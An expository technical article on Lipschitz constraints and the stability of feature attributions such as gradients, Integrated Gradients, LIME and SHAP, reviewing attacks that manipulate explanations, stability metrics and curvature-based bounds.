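# Lipschitz constraints for stable feature attributions in neural networks

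## Feature attributions and why they can change abruptly

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a machine learning model's output. In an image, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. In a loan application, they might be income, debts and years at the current address. Developers use attributions to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor or loan officer may use them to decide whether to trust the model's output. However, two nearly identical inputs that the model classifies the same way can receive very different attributions. One response is to impose a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast the attribution may change as the input changes.

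### The classifier as a function

A neural network classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To compute the logits, the network alternates weighted sums with a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once training has set the weights, the logit S(x) of any one class is a function of the input that we can differentiate.

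Many attribution methods explain the logit and not the probability, because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. With the model and the method both fixed, the function that takes an input and returns its attribution is the explanation map. An explanation map is stable if similar inputs receive similar explanations. ("Robustness" here refers only to predictions.)

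### The attribution methods

The gradient of S at x is the list of its partial derivatives, each the rate at which the logit changes when only one feature changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored pixels by the size of these derivatives, reasoning that near any given image the network is roughly linear, with the gradient as its weights. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

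Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to x, and multiplies the average for each feature by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, so x receives a score of ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′).

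SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, also averages gradients, but over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added.

The remaining methods remove features and observe how the output changes. In the simplest, occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of words or image patches, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to samples closer to the original. Its coefficients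 are the attribution.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as the change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Exact computation is rarely feasible because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression recovers the same scores with a particular choice of sample weights.

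### Lipschitz constants and the Hessian

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for every pair of inputs a and b. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. The function x² has no finite Lipschitz constant because it keeps getting steeper, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. A local Lipschitz constant is a bound that only needs to hold near a given point. For functions of many variables, distances replace the absolute values.

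A Lipschitz constraint on a function limits how fast its output changes, but not how fast its gradient changes, and this causes most of the difficulty with gradient attributions. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 are 0.002 apart and their outputs differ by only 0.001, but their derivatives differ by 1, which is 500 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero from opposite sides. A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces joined at such kinks, so its gradient can jump whenever the input crosses from one piece to the next. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list Lipschitz stability among the axioms an attribution might satisfy and note that raw gradients fail it in practice.

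Where the derivative does change smoothly, the Hessian measures how fast. It is the d-by-d matrix H of second derivatives, with entries ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and for a small change δ to the input

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its Hessian is zero. A larger Hessian means higher curvature, which lets a gradient attribution change faster. The Hessian of a ReLU network is also zero inside each linear piece, but this doesn't capture the changes in gradient, which all occur at the kinks between pieces. Researchers therefore often replace ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth approximation whose derivative rises from 0 to 1 with a maximum slope of β/4. With a large β, softplus closely matches ReLU and still has a usable second derivative.

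### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

By 2017 it was well known that an imperceptible change to an image could change a network's prediction. A newer question was whether the explanation could change while the prediction stayed the same. In June of that year, Smilkov and colleagues partly answered it by moving an image a tiny distance in a random direction and tracking the partial derivatives for one pixel. All the images along the path looked the same to a person, and the network classified them all correctly, but the derivatives varied by a significant fraction of the largest entry in the gradient.

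A few months later, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) deliberately induced such changes by searching for the perturbation δ that altered the attribution most without changing the predicted class or moving any pixel value by more than a set amount. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the k features that had ranked highest, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a region chosen in advance. Each took 300 small steps along the gradient of its objective. The search used softplus in place of ReLU, but the resulting images also changed the original ReLU network's attributions.

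They tested 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a network called SqueezeNet. The attributions were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. Even in the control condition, where every pixel moved up or down at random by 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would overlap by about 2%. The deliberate attacks changed the attributions far more than the noise did, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them. In one case, the network still classified a picture as a trailer truck while the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck.

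Top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scored features that two attributions have in common, makes the effect of random noise look larger than it would to a viewer because it counts a shift to the neighbouring pixel as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact and mainly disturbed small pockets.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match a target of their choosing. Their perturbed image x + δ minimises

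‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation map, hᵗ the target heatmap, g the network's output and γ a weight that balances the two terms. In a typical run hᵗ was the heatmap of some other image, so that a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation for a cat. Their best-known example replaces a heatmap with a legible sentence announcing that the explanation was manipulated. They ran 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The methods included plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, along with three that pass scores backwards through the network under modified rules. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.

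Both attacks compute derivatives through the network, so whoever runs them needs access to its weights.

### Why the attacks work

Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The inputs that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. A perturbation that doesn't change the output moves along this surface. If the gradient turns sharply over a short move, the surface must bend sharply there, so attackers exploit high curvature.

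Ghorbani and colleagues place more emphasis on the number of input features. They consider a model S = g(w·x), which applies a non-linear function g to a single weighted sum. Under a perturbation δ, each feature's gradient changes by the relative amount (w·δ)·g″(w·x)/g′(w·x). If an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a fixed length of w, that sum can grow as the square root of the number of features, so changes too small to see in each feature can together change the gradient a lot.

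I think this model explains less than it seems to.

The gradient of a single unit with weights w is always a multiple of w, so a perturbation scales every feature's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two units with different weights. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet images, which fits the idea that dimension matters, although the two tests also used different networks. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction that changes the attribution fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. The two directions can be nearly perpendicular, so a network with robust predictions may still have unstable explanations.

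### Accident, manipulation and what is at stake

Explanations can be unstable even when nobody is attacking the model. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit. The classifier's confidence barely moved, but the explanations varied considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion, neither of which uses gradients. They also searched for worst cases, and in one, a photograph of a bull mastiff and a barely altered copy received probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same class but had remarkably different gradient heatmaps. The difference between random and worst-case changes matters when choosing a remedy. Explanations that are stable on average may be enough for sensor noise or typing errors, but a deliberate attacker will look for a nearby input where they are unstable.

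For debugging, accidental instability is the main concern. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. They then knew what to fix in the data. If the highlighted words had changed with every trivial edit to a post, a developer could not have known which ones to investigate.

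An auditor who checks a sample of decisions for reliance on, say, a proxy for race has to assume that the explanations also hold for similar cases outside the sample. The operator may also have something to hide. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, separates manipulation of the input from manipulation of the model and of the whole system that produces the explanation. A Lipschitz constraint addresses only manipulation of the input, so it does not protect against an operator who shows the auditor a different model.

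Abrupt changes in attributions also raise a fairness problem when the law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Two people with almost the same file could receive different reasons for the same refusal, and each might then spend a year improving the wrong thing.

The explanation may not be what needs repair when an attribution changes abruptly. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input, and that the network itself is fragile. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across similar inputs.

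### Where a constraint can act

A developer can impose the constraint during training by adding a loss penalty for gradients that are large or change quickly. Smilkov and colleagues suggested penalizing the size of the partial derivatives. A developer can also change the architecture, using layers with bounded Lipschitz constants or smooth activations instead of ReLU, which limits what the network can compute regardless of the training data. Both approaches change the model, so they may change its predictions. A third option is to apply the constraint to the explanation method, as when SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input. This post-hoc approach leaves predictions unchanged, but the attribution then describes the model's average behaviour around the input, which can differ from its behaviour at the input itself.

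## What it means for an explanation to be Lipschitz, and how it is measured

To limit how fast an explanation changes, we must first specify which inputs to compare and how to measure the change. Let φ be the explanation map, so that φ(x) is the list of scores for an input x, and let ‖a − b‖ be the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers a and b.

### Continuity, global bounds and local bounds

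The map φ is continuous at x if φ(x′) comes as close as we like to φ(x) once x′ is close enough to x. Continuity rules out jumps but doesn't limit steepness. For example, the derivative of softplus is continuous, but with β = 1,000, changing the input by 0.001 can change the derivative by almost 0.25.

Global Lipschitz continuity does limit steepness. It requires a single finite number L such that

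‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ L·‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Sarpong and Commey use this global form for their Lipschitz stability axiom and list continuity as a separate, strictly weaker axiom. In their comparison of methods, they record only continuity and say that Integrated Gradients satisfies it. This is true if the model's gradient is continuous, but Integrated Gradients can be discontinuous for ReLU networks. For example, take the model ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0). On the path to the input (1, 0.99), the gradient is always (1, −1), so the scores are 1 and −0.99. Changing the input to (1, 1.01) changes the output by only 0.01, but the gradient along the new path is zero, so both scores become zero.

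A global Lipschitz constant L has to be large enough for wherever the explanation changes fastest in the entire input space. An explanation map that changes slowly around every real photograph could therefore still have an enormous global constant because of its behaviour on images of static. This is a better objection to a global bound than the one Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave when they rejected it, which was that there is no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs. Their objection isn't quite right because a global bound allows explanations to differ by up to L times the distance between inputs, which is a lot for distant inputs.

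Their alternative is local. It requires that for every input x₀ there are a radius δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

Because δ and L may both depend on x₀, this condition is very easy to meet. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear piece, so for any input that doesn't lie exactly on a kink, we can choose δ small enough to stay inside the piece, and the condition holds with L = 0. Raw gradients therefore satisfy the condition almost everywhere, even though they are a standard example of unstable explanations. The condition is a useful test only if we fix δ in advance.

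This estimate also compares x₀ only with its neighbours, whereas the usual textbook definition also compares the neighbours with each other. Suppose the explanation jumps by 0.05 at a distance of 0.05 from x₀. The ratio measured from x₀ is only 1, but the ratio between two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily large if they are close enough together.

### Estimating the local constant

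With a fixed radius ε, the quantity to estimate is

L̂(x₀) = max ‖φ(x₀) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x₀ − x‖, over all x with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Many explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so a search for this maximum often cannot follow a gradient, and every explanation takes time to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. They set ε to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For convenience, they searched a box, in which each feature can move by up to 0.1, instead of a ball. In high dimensions, the box extends much further than the ball. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, its corners are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre, compared with the ball's radius of 0.1.

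Every ratio that the search finds really occurs, so the largest one is a lower bound on the true maximum. The search can therefore reveal instability but cannot prove stability. If it returns 2, the constant could still be 50 or more, especially after only 200 trials in 784 dimensions. One method may also get a lower estimate than another only because it is harder to search, which makes comparisons less reliable.

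Proving that an explanation is stable requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which must be derived mathematically from the model and the explanation method. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) describe the Lipschitz constants of a deep network and of its gradient as generally intractable, except for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose architecture controls the constants.

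For data with discrete features, where a small continuous change may make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a weaker, sample-based version. It uses the same ratio but takes the maximum only over other test inputs within ε of x₀. This takes little computation and compares only real examples. However, the result depends on the test set, because adding examples can only raise it, and an input with no others within ε has nothing to be compared with.

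The ratio can also be large when the change in the explanation is negligible. If a score shifts by 0.001 between two inputs that are 0.000001 apart, the ratio is 1,000. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such definitions, contrasts the ratio with max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r, not divided by the distance. If the local constant is L over that radius, max-sensitivity is at most L·r. A small max-sensitivity doesn't guarantee a small L, because the explanation can still make small jumps. A few isolated points can determine either maximum, so some researchers prefer the average change over random neighbours, which random sampling can estimate without bias.

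A Lipschitz constant is also harder to estimate for LIME and SHAP, because they usually rely on random samples. Two runs on the same input can give different scores, so the numerator of the ratio may not shrink to zero as the two inputs get closer, and the ratio can grow without limit. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measured this variation separately by running each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets and counting how many of the top features had clearly separated distributions of scores. For a random forest, SHAP separated at least as many features as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores hardly varied between runs. Lipschitz estimates for such methods should therefore be made after measuring this variation, or with a fixed random seed.

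### The 2018 measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on classifiers of points in a plane. Both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a two-layer neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points and often differed from each other.

They then trained random forests on several standard tabular datasets and estimated the local constants of LIME and SHAP on 200 test inputs from each (a figure caption gives 100). In an example from the Boston housing data, two extremely close inputs received considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a dataset of mostly categorical features about criminal defendants, they explained a logistic regression and used the sample-based version on about 600 test examples.

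Using random forests makes the tabular results hard to interpret. A random forest averages decision trees, so its output is a step function that jumps wherever an input crosses one of the trees' thresholds. A faithful explanation may have to jump there too, in which case a high ratio is due at least as much to the model as to LIME or SHAP.

The tests on handwritten digits avoid this problem because the model being explained was a convolutional network, whose output is continuous. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods on 100 digits: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The worst-case changes affected all seven significantly, and LIME most. They attribute LIME's greater sensitivity to its superpixels, patches of similar adjacent pixels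 that it removes together.

The search required so much computation on larger photographs that they ran it on only a few. One was the photograph of the bull mastiff, whose heatmap changed while the prediction barely did. This sample is enough to show that such cases exist, but too small to estimate how common they are.

They concluded that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which only query the model, are more prone to instability than gradient methods. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP can't explain this difference, since fewer trials tend to produce lower estimates of instability. Random variation between runs and the units of the scores could each explain some of it.

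### Scale, units and decision boundaries

Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 10 leaves every decision unchanged, because the highest logit is still the highest. It also divides the gradient of each logit, and that gradient's Lipschitz constant, by 10. By this measure the explanations become ten times more stable, although the model still gives its features the same relative weight. Only its confidence changes. With two classes whose logits differ by 10, for example, the softmax probability of the top class falls from 0.99995 to 0.73. Penalising the constant in training may therefore partly reward smaller logits.

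This also affects methods designed for stability. Myana and colleagues' method divides the change in output at each step of the Integrated Gradients path among the features, weighted by a softmax of the squared gradients divided by a temperature τ. They found that τ = 3 works well across several models. Dividing the logits by 10 shrinks the squared gradients by a factor of 100, which has the same effect on the weights as raising τ from 3 to 300. The weights become more uniform, so the attribution is more stable but distinguishes less between features.

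Rescaling the inputs also changes an explanation's Lipschitz constant. If we store pixels as numbers from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, all distances become 255 times smaller. Each derivative becomes 255 times larger, because the same change in the logit now happens over a shorter distance. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient therefore grows by a factor of 255², or 65,025. SHAP scores are in units of the model's output and don't change, so their constant grows by a factor of only 255. The choice of pixel scale could therefore change the result of a comparison between gradients and SHAP.

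Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mistakenly call their estimates "unitless". They add that no single value is ideal and that they interpret the estimates by comparing methods. But Subhash and colleagues point out that this comparison is difficult because different methods produce scores of different magnitudes. In tabular data, the units also determine which inputs count as neighbours. With a radius of 0.1, an applicant's income can vary by ten cents if the dataset records it in euros, and by 100 euros if the dataset records it in thousands of euros.

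At a decision boundary, the local constant depends on which class the software explains. In a linear classifier with two classes, the logits have constant gradients w₁ and w₂. If the software always explains the winning class, the attribution jumps from w₁ to w₂ at the boundary, so the local constant there is infinite even though both gradients are constant. If the software explains the same class on both sides, the local constant is zero. Which choice is better depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. An applicant who narrowly fails and one who narrowly succeeds may reasonably want different explanations, and as Subhash and colleagues note, a bound on the local constant forces explanations to be insensitive even to small input changes that alter the prediction.

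### Relative stability

One way to fix the scale problem is to divide each attribution by its length before comparing. Multiplying all the logits by a constant then has no effect. However, normalising magnifies tiny differences between attributions that are close to zero, as gradients can be where the output has levelled off. For example, the attributions (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost the same, but after normalisation they become (1, 0) and (0, 1).

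Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes instead. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖,

where the divisions inside the norms go feature by feature, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers only neighbours x′ that the model assigns to the same class as x. (Agarwal and colleagues write the 2018 estimate with this condition too, but the original formula lacks it.) Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

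A model can behave differently on two inputs even when it predicts the same class for both. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points and found neighbours with the same predicted class but very different internal representations, some closer to those of the opposite class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases. Relative representation stability therefore divides the change in the explanation by the percentage change in a hidden layer, rather than by the change in the input. For users who can't see inside the model, relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

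Percentages remove the effect of units, since converting euros to thousands of euros changes neither ratio in RIS, but they don't help if a scale has an arbitrary zero. For example, a rise of one degree from 20°C is 5% in Celsius but 2.6% in Fahrenheit. Percentages also give the most weight to the features that matter least. If an unimportant score rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its relative change in the numerator is 99, while that of a top score that falls by half is only 0.5 in size. The fraction is undefined when a score or an input is zero, as in a black pixel.

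The output version also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction, because it divides a percentage change by an absolute one. Dividing the logits by 10 doesn't change the numerator but shrinks the denominator, so the explanation appears ten times less stable, rather than ten times more stable as on the 2018 measure.

Agarwal and colleagues link their measures by inequalities. The input version is at most the product of the representation version, the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layer, and the ratio ‖h₁(x)‖/‖x‖, where h₁(x) is that layer's output. They derive this from the fact that a Lipschitz layer's output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. But they also treat dividing feature by feature as if it were dividing by the vector's overall length, and the two can differ greatly when features have different sizes. The inequality is therefore not guaranteed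 in general, although it held in all their experiments. On average, the bound was 233% higher than the measured value.

The experiments used 100 test inputs from each of three tabular datasets (German credit records, COMPAS and US census incomes), with 50 perturbed copies of each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, outperforming the others by 12.7% on average. Its noise setting was 0.05, the same value used to generate the perturbed copies, which may have helped it.

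*There is More to Attention* (2025) uses another measure that takes the model's behaviour into account, Local Surrogate Stability, which Xu-Darme and colleagues proposed in 2023. It approximates the output near x₀ with a linear model whose slope is the attribution at x₀. An explanation scores worse if it changes when the output doesn't.

### Axioms and scores proposed in 2026

Besides their axioms, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attributions. They recommend that these studies include at least one measure of stability, such as max-sensitivity or an estimated Lipschitz constant, and at least one measure of faithfulness.

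*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) starts from four axioms, two of which concern Lipschitz constants. One is a local bound that, unlike the 2018 definition, covers every pair of inputs in a ball around x. Any finite constant satisfies it, however large. The other limits how far the average explanation can move when the data distribution shifts, and assumes the kind of global constant that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rejected. The remaining two axioms cover duplicated features, such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and small updates to the model.

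The Explanation Reliability Index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and those produced after small random changes to the input. It is designed to measure stability under typical conditions rather than under attack. If 99 of 100 perturbed copies receive the same explanation as the original and one differs by 1, then Δ is 0.01 and the index is 0.99. The index also depends on the scale of the explanations if the distance does. With Euclidean distance and gradient explanations, dividing the logits by 10 could reduce Δ from 1 to 0.1 and raise the index from 0.5 to 0.91. Mutual information and a related statistic were among the best performers in the accompanying benchmark, but both describe the whole dataset and so can't vary between inputs.

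The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability, from Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, handles scale better. It ranks features by the size of their scores and gives the feature of rank r a weight proportional to 1/r. With 20 features, the top five receive 63.5% of the total weight. The index is

CIES(x) = max(0, 1 − D / ‖φ(x)‖_w),

where D is the weighted sum of the absolute changes in the scores, averaged over 20 noisy copies of x, and ‖φ(x)‖_w is the weighted sum of the absolute scores themselves. A value of 0.9 means that the typical change is 10% of the explanation's size. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing, and unimportant features have little influence. The noise is nominally 3% of each numerical feature, but the published algorithm adds it after rescaling the data, so it is not 3% of a customer's actual bill.

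If an explanation has a local Lipschitz constant L, its index is at least 1 − L·‖w‖·δ̄/‖φ(x)‖_w, where w is the list of weights and δ̄ is the average distance to the noisy copies. But an explanation can have a large L and still score well on the index. Văduva and colleagues show this with SHAP explanations of four kinds of tree-based model on three business datasets. For comparison, they converted the largest and the average Lipschitz ratio among the 20 copies into scores with the formula 1/(1 + ratio), so that a higher score means a more stable explanation on every measure.

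| Measure | Random forest | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility index | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Score from largest ratio | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Score from average ratio | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

CatBoost nearly matches the random forest on the credibility index but is far behind on both Lipschitz scores. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to a few unimportant features with volatile scores. Units may also contribute. By default, the SHAP software for trees explains a random forest in probabilities but explains the three other models, all gradient-boosted, in log-odds, which cover a much wider range. The published algorithm shows no change to this default. If they kept it, part of the gap is again due to scale.

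Some explanations are much worse than the average. On a dataset about employees who quit, Văduva and colleagues balanced the classes by adding synthetic examples of the rarer one. LightGBM's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the rarer class, then rose from 0.375 to 0.448, but its average credibility index fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and the index was zero for at least one employee.

They also checked whether the index only measures how stable the predictions are. For random forests, its rank correlation with the stability of the predicted probability was 0.72, so much of the forests' apparent advantage may come from the model rather than from SHAP. For the boosted models, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44.

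## How a network's smoothness limits the stability of its attributions

A network's gradient attributions can change drastically between nearby inputs even if its output never does. Removal-based attributions such as occlusion and exact SHAP can't change this way if the network is smooth on every input, including those with features removed, because they use only the network's outputs, while gradient attributions use its slope.

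### Gradient attributions and curvature

The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output equals the greatest length of its gradient, a standard result that Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, restates for networks. For a gradient attribution, the same rule applies one derivative higher. Suppose the logit S has a continuous Hessian H. Along the straight line from input a to input b, the small changes in the gradient add up to

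∇S(b) − ∇S(a) = ∫₀¹ H(a + t(b − a))·(b − a) dt.

The size of H here is its spectral norm ‖H‖, the most by which it can stretch any vector. If K is the largest value of ‖H‖ over all inputs, then

‖∇S(b) − ∇S(a)‖ ≤ K·‖b − a‖.

The explanation map's Lipschitz constant is exactly K, the largest norm of the Hessian H. It can't be smaller, because where ‖H‖ is close to K, a very short step in the direction that H stretches most changes the gradient by almost K times the step's length.

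The network's own Lipschitz constant L doesn't appear in this bound, and a small L does not imply a small K. For example, f(x) = sin(100x)/100 has derivative cos(100x), which never exceeds 1 in size, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Between x = 0 and x = 0.0314 (π/100), the output is 0 at both ends and never rises above 0.01, but the gradient goes from 1 to −1, so the explanation changes about 64 times as much as the input. The second derivative is −100·sin(100x), so K = 100. Replacing 100 with a million in f would raise K to a million and leave L at 1.

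A function can also have a large L and a small K. The function 1,000x has L = 1,000, but K = 0 because its gradient is the same everywhere. For this reason, Sengupta and colleagues use a linear model as their example of a model with perfectly stable explanations.

L does limit the total size of a change in the gradient. No gradient is longer than L, so two gradients can differ by at most 2L, as they do in the sine example. But this change can happen over an arbitrarily short distance.

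The stability of gradient times input depends on both constants. Its change between two inputs has one part due to the change in the features and another due to the change in the gradient, so its Lipschitz constant is at most L + MK, where M is the largest absolute value of any feature. For Integrated Gradients the bound is L + MK/2, where M is now the largest distance between a feature and its baseline. The second term is halved because, when the input changes, points along the path from the baseline move half as far as the input on average.

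### Kinks and softplus

A ReLU network's Lipschitz constant L is always finite. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of the composed functions, and ReLU's constant is 1, so L is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. However, the gradient's Lipschitz constant K is usually infinite, because the gradient jumps at the kinks. For a hidden unit that contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the logit, the gradient jumps by |a|·‖w‖. K is finite only if the kinks cancel, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere.

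Softplus replaces the jump in ReLU's derivative with a slope of at most β/4. Its derivative is the sigmoid σ = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose slope, β·σ·(1 − σ), is largest when σ = ½. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient's Lipschitz constant K is at most β/4 times the sum of |a|·‖w‖² over the hidden units, where a is a unit's output weight and w is its input weight vector. In deeper networks, the weights of the other layers also multiply this curvature.

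The more closely softplus matches ReLU, the more curvature it has. The gap between the two functions is widest at zero, where it is 0.69/β, and halving this gap doubles the largest second derivative. Raising β from 10 to 1,000 shrinks the gap from 0.069 to 0.0007 and increases the largest second derivative from 2.5 to 250.

### Why a Lipschitz network is enough for removal-based attributions

If we explain the sine function by occlusion, with 0 as the baseline, the score of x is f(x) − f(0) = sin(100x)/100, which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 0.0314. The score changes only as fast as the output, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

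With d features, occlusion gives feature i the score f(x) − f(x without i). When the input moves by a distance δ, each of these two outputs changes by at most Lδ, so the score changes by at most 2Lδ. If all d scores change that much, the list of scores moves by 2√d·Lδ. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, extended this reasoning to a whole family of methods. Their bound is

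‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g·h·‖x − x′‖,

where g depends on how the method removes features and h on how it combines the resulting outputs.

The factor h is 2√d for single-feature occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, with equal weight on each subset. The factor is √d for RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random subsets that include it.

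The factor g is L if the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data independently of the remaining features. Some versions of SHAP instead draw values that are likely given the remaining features, which makes g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how fast the distribution of the removed features can change as the remaining ones change. Accounting for correlations in the data can therefore make an explanation less stable. For two standardised Gaussian features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M ≈ 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99, and M is infinite at perfect correlation.

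The theorem assumes that f is L-Lipschitz on all inputs, including unrealistic ones, and that the method computes its averages exactly, although an appendix extends the analysis to averages estimated by sampling. The bound on the model's output, B, matters only when features are removed in a way that respects their correlations. B equals 1 if the model outputs probabilities, but logits may be unbounded.

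The bound can be very loose. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, 2√d is 448. But for a linear model with a baseline of zero, feature i's score is wᵢxᵢ, and the true constant is the largest |wᵢ|, which is at most L. For Banzhaf values, the paper's results imply a tighter bound than its theorem. A second inequality in the paper uses the Euclidean norm of the output changes across all 2^d subsets. Each output changes by at most Lδ, so this norm is at most 2^(d/2)·Lδ. For Banzhaf values, the inequality multiplies the norm by 2/2^(d/2), so the attribution changes by at most 2Lδ, regardless of the number of features.

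To test the theorem, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 synthetic examples with four features, two of them perfectly correlated. They moved 50 test inputs in random directions, 50 times at each of 50 distances up to 2. The Shapley values never changed by more than the bound. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the highest observed rate of change grew in proportion. When features were removed in a way that respects their correlations, the theoretical bound was infinite, although the observed changes were finite.

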